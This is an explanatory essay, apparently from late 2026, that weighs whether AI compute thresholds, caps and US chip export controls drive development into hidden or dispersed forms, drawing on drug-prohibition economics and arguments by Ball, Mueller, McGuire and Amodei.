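# Would restricting AI compute push development into forms that are harder to monitor?

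## Compute limits and what makes AI development easy or hard to monitor

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips that very few companies can make. Since 2022 governments have used this limited supply to monitor advanced AI and, in some cases, to slow its development. The European Union and California impose legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The United States requires a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China.

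Critics of compute limits argue that developers who cannot get compute openly, or who want to avoid the duties that come with it, may learn to work with fewer chips, scatter the work over many sites, or hide it. The drug-law reformer Richard Cowan made a similar argument in 1986, when he proposed an "iron law of prohibition" that says harder enforcement makes illegal drugs more potent.

A compute limit might slow AI somewhat, but if it also pushes development into forms that are harder to monitor, governments could lose sight of who is building what. A government that decides against a limit because it wrongly expects this effect gives up one of its few physical means of controlling AI.

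### Training, inference and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts its data well. The data are mostly text, cut into short pieces called tokens. Running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference.

Both consist of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total compute used for a model to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. The difference matters in law because some rules use total compute and others use chip speed.

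A rule of thumb gives the training total without any access to the developer's machines:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.) A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, which the same model would exceed with 17 trillion tokens.

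Inference needs only the 2 FLOP per parameter, so this model uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP on each token it reads or writes. At that rate, processing some 45 trillion tokens would take as much compute as training the model. A popular service can process that many, but inference is easier to split up than training because it comes in small pieces that any number of machines can share.

Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, can do just under 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision usual in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, one chip would need about 720 years to train the model above, and ten thousand chips would need under four weeks. So developers link thousands of chips into a cluster. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even when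 its parts are far apart. They add that the parts are usually in one large data centre, because communication over a distance reduces efficiency.

### Thresholds, caps and export controls

People speak of "compute limits" as if they were one policy, but three quite different instruments go by the name.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies, and every threshold now in law triggers only duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires developers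 of models above it to publish information about their models' safety and report critical incidents. The first threshold was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required reports on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

A threshold of this kind leaves the developer free to build the model. Pistillo and colleagues argue that it should work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a way to judge how dangerous a model is. If it works that way, the incentive to evade it should be about equal to the cost of the scrutiny, which is modest for a company that can afford 10^26 FLOP of compute.

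A cap would forbid runs above a given size. No government has enacted one, though some advocates want one in an international agreement. Sastry and colleagues describe one way to build a cap into the hardware, by physically limiting how many chips can be networked together.

Export controls require a licence to sell listed chips or equipment to certain countries or buyers. They deny compute to a rival but don't require the rival to report how it uses compute. Most of the evidence on displacement in AI comes from export controls because they are the only one of the three instruments that has kept large amounts of compute from developers who wanted it.

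### US chip controls in December 2026

The present controls date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, the licence requirement has also covered firms headquartered in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever they operate. After the government dropped a later rule, some exporters doubted that this still applied. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it does, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

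Until January 2026, US officials reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200, when the exporter ships them from the United States to users in China or Macau. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its American customers have received, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, which would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could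 add that year. This estimate is an upper limit, not a count of chips delivered.

The January rule requires license applicants to list any remote users of the chips who are, or whose parent company is, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The buyer must also screen its customers. A licensed sale therefore leaves a record of where the chips went and who uses them. Smuggling leaves no comparable record, and neither does refusing a license.

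In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its controls on rented compute. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country. The Bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Federal Register document 2026-23529, narrows that gap. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips when the parties know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Officials review applications case by case. Data centres that already provided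 such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Chips bound for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that no one ever enforced.

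Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would take nearly a year to train the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model described above. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough compute without a licence for smaller models and a good deal of inference, but not enough to compete at the frontier from a single site.

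The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance workloads between them. The drafters evidently expected operators to split their capacity. Compute in unlinked centres does not seem to count towards a combined total, at least until someone networks them to train one model. The rule also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social networks. The same chips can run a recommender or train a language model, so an operator who relies on the exception needs to know what its customer is doing. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so these details may change.

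### Why regulators chose compute

Building an AI model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data, code or a finished model at almost no cost, and the original owner still has it, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four properties that more or less follow from this difference.

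Compute is detectable because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because governments can block access to chips far more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading. It is also quantifiable, so lawmakers can specify an amount and inspectors can check it. Finally, its supply is concentrated. A handful of companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

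Pistillo and colleagues add that compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A regulator who relies on compute therefore knows in advance which projects to ask about.

Some of these properties are more reliable than others. Detectability depends on how many chips are in one place. Ten thousand chips in one building need their own power supply, but might attract no attention if spread across two hundred ordinary server rooms. Quantifiability doesn't depend on where the chips are, but the count is useful only as long as a given number of FLOP corresponds to roughly the same level of ability. Concentration of supply looks the hardest to evade, since a secret project needs chips from the same few factories as everyone else. However, a government that controls which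 chips leave those factories does not automatically know where a chip is two years later.

Advocates of compute governance know about these weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues list several limits of the approach: algorithmic and hardware progress, dangerous specialised models that need little compute, and incentives for diversion and evasion. Advocates and critics therefore disagree mostly about how much displacement to expect and how far a regulator can track it.

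### Three forms of displacement

Displacement occurs when restricting an activity causes it to shift to another form, place or group of actors. Critics of compute limits fear three kinds of displacement.

One is a shift toward efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of compute. Multiplying it by physical compute gives effective compute. If a developer short of chips finds a method twice as efficient, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train now takes 4.5 × 10^24. That puts the model well below the EU's threshold and halves the chips it needs, without changing its abilities. Because the method is an idea, others can copy it, including people whom chip controls would never have affected.

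Developers could also move training to dispersed sites. They may use distributed training, in which one owner trains a single model across several separate places, or decentralised training, in which many independent owners contribute machines. Either would replace one conspicuous building with a number of ordinary ones. A developer could also avoid reporting requirements through compute structuring, which means splitting a training run so that each part stays below the reporting limit.

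The last is a shift into secrecy, such as smuggled chips, capacity rented through front companies, or a state project that publishes nothing. The work need not change technically, and a hidden cluster may look just like a declared one. But outsiders lose the paperwork, the conference talks by staff, and the research papers that help them learn what a laboratory can do.

### Cause, size and the right comparison

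Developers today achieve more with less compute, and some train across several sites, but these facts alone settle little about whether restricting compute would push AI development into forms that are harder to monitor. That prediction combines three questions with separate answers.

Developers may shift to forms of AI development that are harder to monitor for reasons other than compute limits. Compute is expensive, so even a company with unlimited access to chips gains from a cheaper method. Large developers may also spread training over several sites because no single site can supply enough electricity. Evidence that a compute limit caused the shift would be that restricted developers changed more than unrestricted ones, or that they changed when the limit took effect.

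The size of any shift toward hidden development matters relative to the activity that the restriction prevents. Suppose a cap prohibited forty large training runs a year and two of them went ahead in hiding. Critics would be right that the cap had created a hidden sector, but there would still be thirty-eight fewer runs. That count could understate the remaining risk, however, if the two hidden runs belonged to the most reckless developers.

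Whether compute limits make AI development harder to monitor depends on how visible it would otherwise have been. Much of it would be out of regulators' sight even without limits. A company under no reporting duty need not tell anyone what it trains, and a Chinese laboratory with legally bought chips does not admit American inspectors. A hidden cluster of two thousand chips is harder to find than an open one of a hundred thousand, but it can do much less. The effect may also depend on the form development shifts to. An efficient model trained in a declared data centre by a company that publishes its methods is no harder to monitor than an inefficient one, unless monitoring relied only on the FLOP count.

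## The case that restriction drives development out of sight

People who expect compute limits to backfire often reason by analogy with drug prohibition. In "How the Narcs Created Crack" (*National Review*, December 1986), Richard Cowan argued that prohibition had produced crack, a smokable form of cocaine then new to most Americans. He summarized the iron law of prohibition as "the harder the enforcement, the harder the drugs".

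Cowan supplied the name, but much of the economics came from Mark Thornton, who had written a paper on drug potency as a graduate student in the mid-1980s. Thornton recalls in Mises Wire's *Want to Make Drugs Less Lethal?* that the paper simply applied a textbook result, the Alchian–Allen effect, with the risk of getting caught as the added cost. An economics journal asked him twice to revise it but never accepted it. A version appeared in 1998 as *Potency of Illegal Drugs*.

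Thornton (1991) argues that avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling an illegal product, and a bulky product is harder to hide than a compact one. Under American alcohol prohibition (1920–33), bootleggers had a reason to carry whiskey instead of beer, because a lorry full of whiskey held many more drinks and was no easier for the police to spot. Econlib's *Nothing New Thing Under the Sun* extends the reasoning to a switch from bulky marijuana to compact cocaine.

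### Why a charge on bulk favours strength

Adding the same fixed charge to a cheap and an expensive version of a good makes the expensive one cheaper relative to the other. This is called the Alchian–Allen effect, after the two economists who described it in 1964.

Suppose a container of a weak product costs $10 and one of a strong product costs $30. Prohibition then adds $20 to each, to pay the smuggler for the risk of arrest.

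| | Weak product | Strong product | Strong ÷ weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | $10 | $30 | 3 |
| $20 risk per container | $30 | $50 | 1.67 |
| A charge that doubles each price | $20 | $60 | 3 |

If the strong container holds three doses and the weak one holds one, a dose costs $10 in either form before prohibition, and buyers can choose by taste. After prohibition, a dose costs $30 in the weak form and less than $17 in the strong form.

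In general, if the weak product costs *w*, the strong one *s* and the fixed charge is *t*, the price ratio is

(s + t) / (w + t) = 1 + (s − w) / (w + t)

As *t* grows, *s* − *w* stays the same but *w* + *t* increases, so the ratio falls towards 1. A proportional charge multiplies *s* and *w* by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change.

If buyers treat the two products as substitutes and can choose only between them, the change in prices must raise the strong one's share of purchases. If they have a third option, such as giving up drink, that share usually rises, but not always. Even when it does rise, people may well buy less of both products, because both cost more than before.

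In his review of Thornton's book *The Economics of Prohibition*, the economist David Henderson explains the idea to non-economists with the proverb that you might as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb. He liked the theory more than the evidence, because Thornton's figures for the Prohibition years measured spending on each type of drink rather than the quantity bought.

As the bottom row of the table shows, the argument holds only if the restriction penalises bulk but not strength. Burrus (2006), in *The Impact of Weight-Based Penalties on Drug Purity and Consumption*, modelled what happens when drug dealers or their customers become more certain of punishment. If a dealer's penalty rises with the weight of the drugs, as it does under US sentencing guidelines, more enforcement may raise both purity and consumption. If the penalty instead rises with the effective dose (weight times purity),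 more enforcement lowers both. Davies, in *Mandatory Minimum Sentencing, Drug Purity and a Test of Rational Drug Use*, provides some support for the weight-based result, attributing a 42 per cent rise in cocaine purity to minimum sentences that ignored purity.

American law makes an exception for methamphetamine by punishing the purer forms more harshly. The weights that trigger a given sentence differ tenfold, as the drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins discussed in testimony to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025). (He would end the difference by sentencing the pure forms as leniently as the mixture.) Because this rule penalizes strength, the iron law gives no reason to expect it to make methamphetamine purer. Traffickers don't always follow the iron law's logic even where it should apply. *Purity, Price and Production* lists as a puzzle that heroin regularly travels in large, impure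 shipments, which raises the smuggling risk per pure gram.

### From containers to FLOP

A limit on training compute similarly penalizes quantity. The regulator counts FLOP regardless of how much capability the developer gets from each one, just as a sentencing court weighs powder regardless of its potency. Algorithmic efficiency, or capability per FLOP, is the equivalent of potency, and developers can conceal training by using small or scattered clusters.

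Suppose a developer can build a model of a certain ability in two ways. A plain method needs 10^26 FLOP, which costs, say, $100 million. A more efficient method needs a quarter of the compute, which costs $25 million, but the developer must first spend $90 million on research to make it work, for a total of $115 million. When compute is unrestricted, the plain method is cheaper.

Suppose a restriction doubles the cost of every FLOP, because the developer has to pay smugglers or rent through front companies. The plain method now costs $200 million and the better one $140 million, so the developer switches. A tax that doubled the cost of the whole project, including research, would have raised the totals to $200 million and $230 million, and the developer would have stayed with the plain method.

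The switch also makes the project easier to hide because it needs fewer chips. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, about 29,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could do the plain run in a hundred days, while the better method would need about 7,200 to finish in the same time.

The argument is stronger for AI than for drugs in one respect, because the shift would be harder to reverse. A distiller pays to concentrate every barrel, so repealing a drug law that caused a shift to spirits might reverse it. An AI developer pays the $90 million for research only once. The next model made with the better method costs only its compute, so the developer has no reason to go back to the plain method if the restriction ends.

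The analogy is weaker on the buyer's side. Many drinkers would rather have beer, and they drink whiskey under prohibition because it is what they can get. AI developers want as much capability as they can afford with or without a limit, and a laboratory with plenty of chips will still use a more efficient method if it has one. The effect of a limit therefore depends on how much *additional* efficiency it brings about. If a limit cuts a developer's physical compute to a tenth, efficiency has to reach ten times what it would have been without the limit to make up the lost effective compute.

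### Ball on thresholds

The policy writer Dean Ball made the best-developed version of this case in 2024, in two essays for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* starts from the political scientist James C. Scott's idea that states impose simple measures on a complicated reality to make it "legible", or easy to administer. Compute thresholds make AI legible to governments, but Ball doubts they can do so for long.

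Ball's main reason is that compute costs money, so AI companies want to use less of it for a given result even if no law mentions it. Small firms, academics and Chinese companies economise because they have little compute, and the largest developers do so because a tiny gain can save them millions of dollars. A compute threshold gives them another reason, so Ball argues that it works against the trend in AI development and also strengthens that trend. American banking law regulates banks differently according to the capital they hold, which also creates some bad incentives. But banks, unlike AI companies, generally want to increase the quantity the law measures, because they want to grow.

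Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two poor choices. They can raise the threshold as the largest models grow, but then it covers only a few big companies, while smaller companies soon reach the same abilities with much less compute. Or they can leave the threshold alone, and as compute gets cheaper, rules written for the frontier will cover more and more of the industry.

His second essay, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, considers how developers could evade rules that require data centres to check the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. (Ball calls any training across several data centres "decentralised", even if they have the same owner.) Such rules need a threshold, or data centres would have to check every customer. But developers who know the threshold can avoid the checks by splitting a training run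 across facilities so that the piece at each one stays below it. Three or four pieces might be enough. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit.

In 2024, Ball did not know whether a developer could split training across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip, or how many sites it could use and how far apart they could be. He thought it unlikely that training would ever run on millions of home computers. He was confident that distributed training would improve because three groups wanted it: large companies short of power at any one site, universities with a few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers under export controls. Only the Chinese developers wanted it because of a restriction, so on Ball's account much of the technical means of evasion would arrive even without compute limits.

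Ball also points to the growing importance of compute used after training. OpenAI's o1 models, new at the time, got better answers by spending more computation on each question. A threshold on training compute doesn't count that computation, so it could miss the ability a model gains this way. The stated purpose of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had just vetoed, was to regulate the next generation of frontier models, but Ball thought the bill wouldn't have covered either of the first two o1 models.

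Ball ends the essay by predicting a "'War on Drugs'-esque dynamic" if policymakers act as though they control AI, in which they drive much of its development "into the dark" and end up with less control than they began with. He does not work out the economics, and the claim is broader than his argument about thresholds supports. He was not very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would hide its compute, but he did worry that "some other actor" would, which suggests a small hidden sector made up of the developers least willing to comply.

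More recent work supports his point about fragmented customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute thresholds of the EU and of President Biden's order relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Cloud providers hold good billing records, but each sees only its own customers, and a customer turned away by one provider can spread the work over several others. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power and network use is also less accurate when the training is split across providers. Ansari treats these as engineering problems to solve, for example with meters built into chips, rather than as a reason to give up on governing compute.

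### Mueller on the boundary of AI

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to compute limits on different grounds. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, denies that "AI" is a separate thing that a government could regulate. What people call AI is, he argues, a set of applications running on a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software, and nobody can draw a clear line between governing the applications and governing the system. The later article in which Mueller, in *It's Just Distributed Computing*, develops the point maps five proposals for governing AI onto the parts of that system. He concludes that governing AI really means "total control of distributed computing". ("Distributed computing" here is the whole networked system, not the training of one model at several sites.)

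If Mueller is right, a narrow compute limit would leave most of the world's computing uncovered, and restricted work could move there. Preventing that would require monitoring nearly all computing, and Mueller warns that such a concentration of power could backfire on the people who asked for it. He would instead regulate particular uses of machine learning. Such rules give developers no reason to shrink or scatter a training run, but they also don't address a dangerous model until someone uses it.

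The dilemma is real for inference and for small models, which run on many kinds of machine. It is less convincing for the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips working as one system. Mueller treats computing as a continuum, but a government can notice who has bought 29,000 H200s without a sharp definition of AI.

Critics applied similar reasoning to proposals for a pause in AI development. Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* made this argument, and critics raised it again in June 2026 after the AI developer Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), from Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, replied that every state and company would have a strong incentive to defect, and that nobody could force a large country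 to comply even if inspectors could detect violations reliably. It argued that a working pause would need "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

This is mostly a prediction that a pause would collapse, not that it would drive development underground. A government strong enough to ignore a pause has little need to hide it. Secrecy is useful to those who could be punished, such as companies in a country that enforces the pause, or to a state that wants others to keep to it.

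### The price gap and what it pays for

Trade economists explain evasion through price differences. When a barrier makes a good more expensive on one side of a border, anyone who can get it across earns the difference, and a wider gap funds more elaborate smuggling. If a chip sells for $30,000 in the United States and $45,000 in a restricted market, a smuggler with a thousand chips has $15 million to spend on front companies, false paperwork and bribes, and keeps whatever is left. A ban sets no limit on this markup, whereas a 25 per cent tariff would cap it at $7,500 per chip, because buyers could instead import the chip legally and pay the tariff.

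The Alchian–Allen effect applies directly to smuggled chips. Suppose an older chip costs $10,000, a newer one costs $40,000, and smuggling adds $10,000 to each. The newer chip goes from 4 times the price of the older one to 2.5 times. Controls should therefore make the chips that get through more powerful on average, much as smugglers prefer whiskey to beer.

Bauer and Pandya, in *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, add that controls imposed by one country alone may be effective at first but weaken over time and become counterproductive. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, similarly complained in Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a 'failure'* (2025) that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Huang's company sells the chips in question, so his opinion is weaker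 evidence than its sales figures would be.

Supporters of controls also argue that restrictions can displace activity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) discussed a bill to control remote access to chips and warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent computing capacity inside the United States. It concluded that Congress should close both routes at once. Both sides therefore agree that activity moves when one route closes, but critics must also show that it moves somewhere governments can't monitor it.

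### How much incentive each kind of limit adds

A reporting duty creates a far smaller incentive to reduce compute than a cap does. Suppose the developer with two methods must spend $2 million per model on reporting, and wants a model that would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the plain method. The compute would cost $500 million. The better method would cost $125 million for compute and $90 million for research. The developer would adopt it to save $285 million, whether or not it had to report, and the resulting run of 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP would still be above California's threshold. Ball is right that a threshold adds to the existing incentive to use less compute, but in a case like this it adds less than one per cent.

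A threshold also differs from a charge on every FLOP because it imposes no cost below the line and about the same cost at any distance above it. Developers just over the line have the strongest incentive to respond, since they can avoid the cost by cutting a training run by a few per cent. For developers far above it, the Alchian–Allen effect works slightly in the opposite direction, because a fixed cost per model makes a very large model cheaper relative to a large one. Ball accepts reporting requirements at the frontier and objects mainly to thresholds that trigger expensive regulation.

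A hard cap raises the reward for evasion from a saving on paperwork to the value of a frontier model. If the law forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP, the developer that would have spent $500 million on compute can lawfully spend only $10 million on a run. It has to put the remaining $490 million somewhere, and more efficient methods and hidden clusters are two obvious places. This is the critics' strongest case, though the developer would need a fiftyfold gain in efficiency to match the capability of the run it had planned.

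A rule based on capability would give developers no regulatory reason to use less compute, because a developer that reached the same ability with a quarter of the FLOP would face the same duties. It resembles Burrus's penalty on the effective dose. Governments have taken some steps in this direction. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, which reduces the reward for using less compute. In the United States, the Internet Governance Project reports, an executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified set of tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", whose developers can then voluntarily give the government early access. But a capability rule can apply only once there is a model to test, and it gives a developer that wants to avoid the duties a reason to make its model look weaker than it is.

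Drugs and AI also differ in how strength relates to concealment. A more concentrated drug is both stronger and easier to hide. A more efficient training method similarly allows a smaller cluster, but scattering a cluster over many sites generally wastes compute. Under a limit on total FLOP, scattering makes sense only if it prevents the authorities from adding up the compute used at each site.

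## The case that control over chips is hard to escape

Supporters of compute limits mostly accept that some activity will move when a government restricts chips, but they doubt that it can move far. Making the most advanced AI chips requires machines that only one firm in the world knows how to build. Illegal distilling is easier to move because it takes little more than sugar, yeast and a still, so when the police close one still, another can open in the next county.

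### A supply chain with few suppliers

Sastry and colleagues found one or two dominant companies at each stage of chip production. When they wrote in early 2024, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the advanced ones. In 2020 it held about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean a more advanced process), and Samsung held the rest. TSMC in turn depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so although high prices in a restricted market can pay for smuggling, they can't quickly create a competitor to ASML.

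*China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Nvidia's chips with those of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. US rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese firms, so Huawei has to rely on Chinese factories. The best of these belong to SMIC, which can't get the equipment to go beyond 7 nanometres, a process Nvidia last used for a chip it released in 2020. According to the two companies' published plans, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's planned 2026 chips were slower than the Ascend 910C it was already selling.

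Memory is a second bottleneck. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by McGuire, estimated that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million AI dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Huawei lacked high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had put under export control in December 2024.

Huawei is trying to make up for the lower quality of its chips by making more of them. McGuire told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that this can work up to a point, because total computing power is quality times quantity. He made deliberately generous assumptions, with Huawei producing 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would provide only 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's in the first year, 4 per cent in the second and 2 per cent in the third.

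These percentages show who is ahead, but they are a poor guide to what China can build. McGuire assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips in 2026, so 4 per cent of its output is equivalent to 270,000 of those chips. That is many times the 29,000 older H200s that can do a 10^26 FLOP run in a hundred days.

The largest known leak happened inside the supply chain. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made about three million dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the dies' computing power at about a million of Nvidia's H100s, far more than any estimate of smuggling at the time. TSMC's failure to check one customer undid much of the policy, but a government can correct a failure at a known company. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reports that the November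 2026 export rule reimposed restrictions, which the government had not fully enforced, on Chinese shell companies ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung. China can still buy ASML's older immersion lithography machines, though McGuire expects Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year that would ban those sales.

### Who gains from an efficiency improvement

Dean Ball argued that as methods improve, capable models will slip below any compute threshold. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accept this but point out that the same improvements also help whoever has the most compute. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer invests in training compute:

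p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into operations and improves with hardware progress, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. As these functions improve, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect). The names of these effects come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

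The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues note that the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Suppose a large laboratory spends $1 billion on a training run, a company spends $100 million and a university group spends $10 million. Each year, a dollar buys four times as much effective compute as it did the year before. The table shows what each run would have cost with year 0 chips and methods.

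| Year | Laboratory | Company | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $4 billion | $400 million | $40 million |
| 2 | $16 billion | $1.6 billion | $160 million |
| 3 | $64 billion | $6.4 billion | $640 million |
| 4 | $256 billion | $25.6 billion | $2.56 billion |

The company can match the laboratory's first model in year 2, and the university group can in year 4. By then the laboratory is training models that would once have cost $256 billion. It still has ten times the company's effective compute and a hundred times the group's.

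If one developer has *k* times the compute of another and efficiency multiplies by *g* each year, the second reaches any given level log *k* / log *g* years after the first. A tenfold disadvantage therefore means a delay of 1.7 years if efficiency multiplies by 4 each year, or 4.4 years if it multiplies by 1.68.

Both rates come from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The 1.68 rate is a 2020 estimate for algorithms alone, and he thinks progress has probably sped up a lot since. The fourfold rate is his guess for algorithms and hardware together. A developer under export controls gets the better algorithms but not all of the better hardware, so its delay should be longer than the fourfold rate implies.

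Amodei wrote the essay after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the best American models at what looked like a much lower cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use compute more efficiently. Amodei replied that American laboratories would adopt any of DeepSeek's methods they hadn't already found and apply them to far larger clusters. He argued that companies spend everything they save through efficiency on better models instead of buying fewer chips, because more intelligent models are so valuable. His company competes with Chinese laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in keeping the controls, much as Nvidia has in ending them.

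If he is right, the most capable models will keep coming from clusters that are hard to miss. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 there were only about 140 data centres in the size class used to train GPT-4. Amodei thinks a country can hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion. That may be optimistic. McGuire describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China, bought billions of dollars' worth of them without a licence.

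The performance effect also depends on leading developers being free to use their compute, so it is a stronger argument for thresholds and export controls than for a cap. Under a cap, every law-abiding laboratory stops at the same limit, and a hidden developer that exceeds it could have the most powerful model in the world.

### What partial success is worth

A restriction on chips can be worth having even if some chips are smuggled past it. Amodei sees the aim of the export controls as keeping China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful models to need. He doubts that anyone designed the controls to stop a few tens of thousands. On that view, one smuggled shipment is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

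China appears to be short of compute. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. He also calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, those chips would provide more computing power than China could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

How much computing performance export controls withhold also depends on how strict the government makes them. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared the performance of chips under export control with that of other chips. They found that if the US government relaxed its rules, the gap could shrink from 23.6 times to 3.54 times without any evasion.

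A delay helps only if people act during it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use the time between when a dangerous ability appears at a large laboratory and when it spreads to others. Laboratories could test for the ability and warn officials, and they could use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

### If danger begins at a fixed level

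This argument assumes that it matters who is ahead, as it probably does in a military rivalry. But suppose that any model above a certain level can help its user design a dangerous virus. If the laboratory in the table reaches that level in year 0, the university group reaches it in year 4, and the laboratory's hundredfold lead doesn't prevent this.

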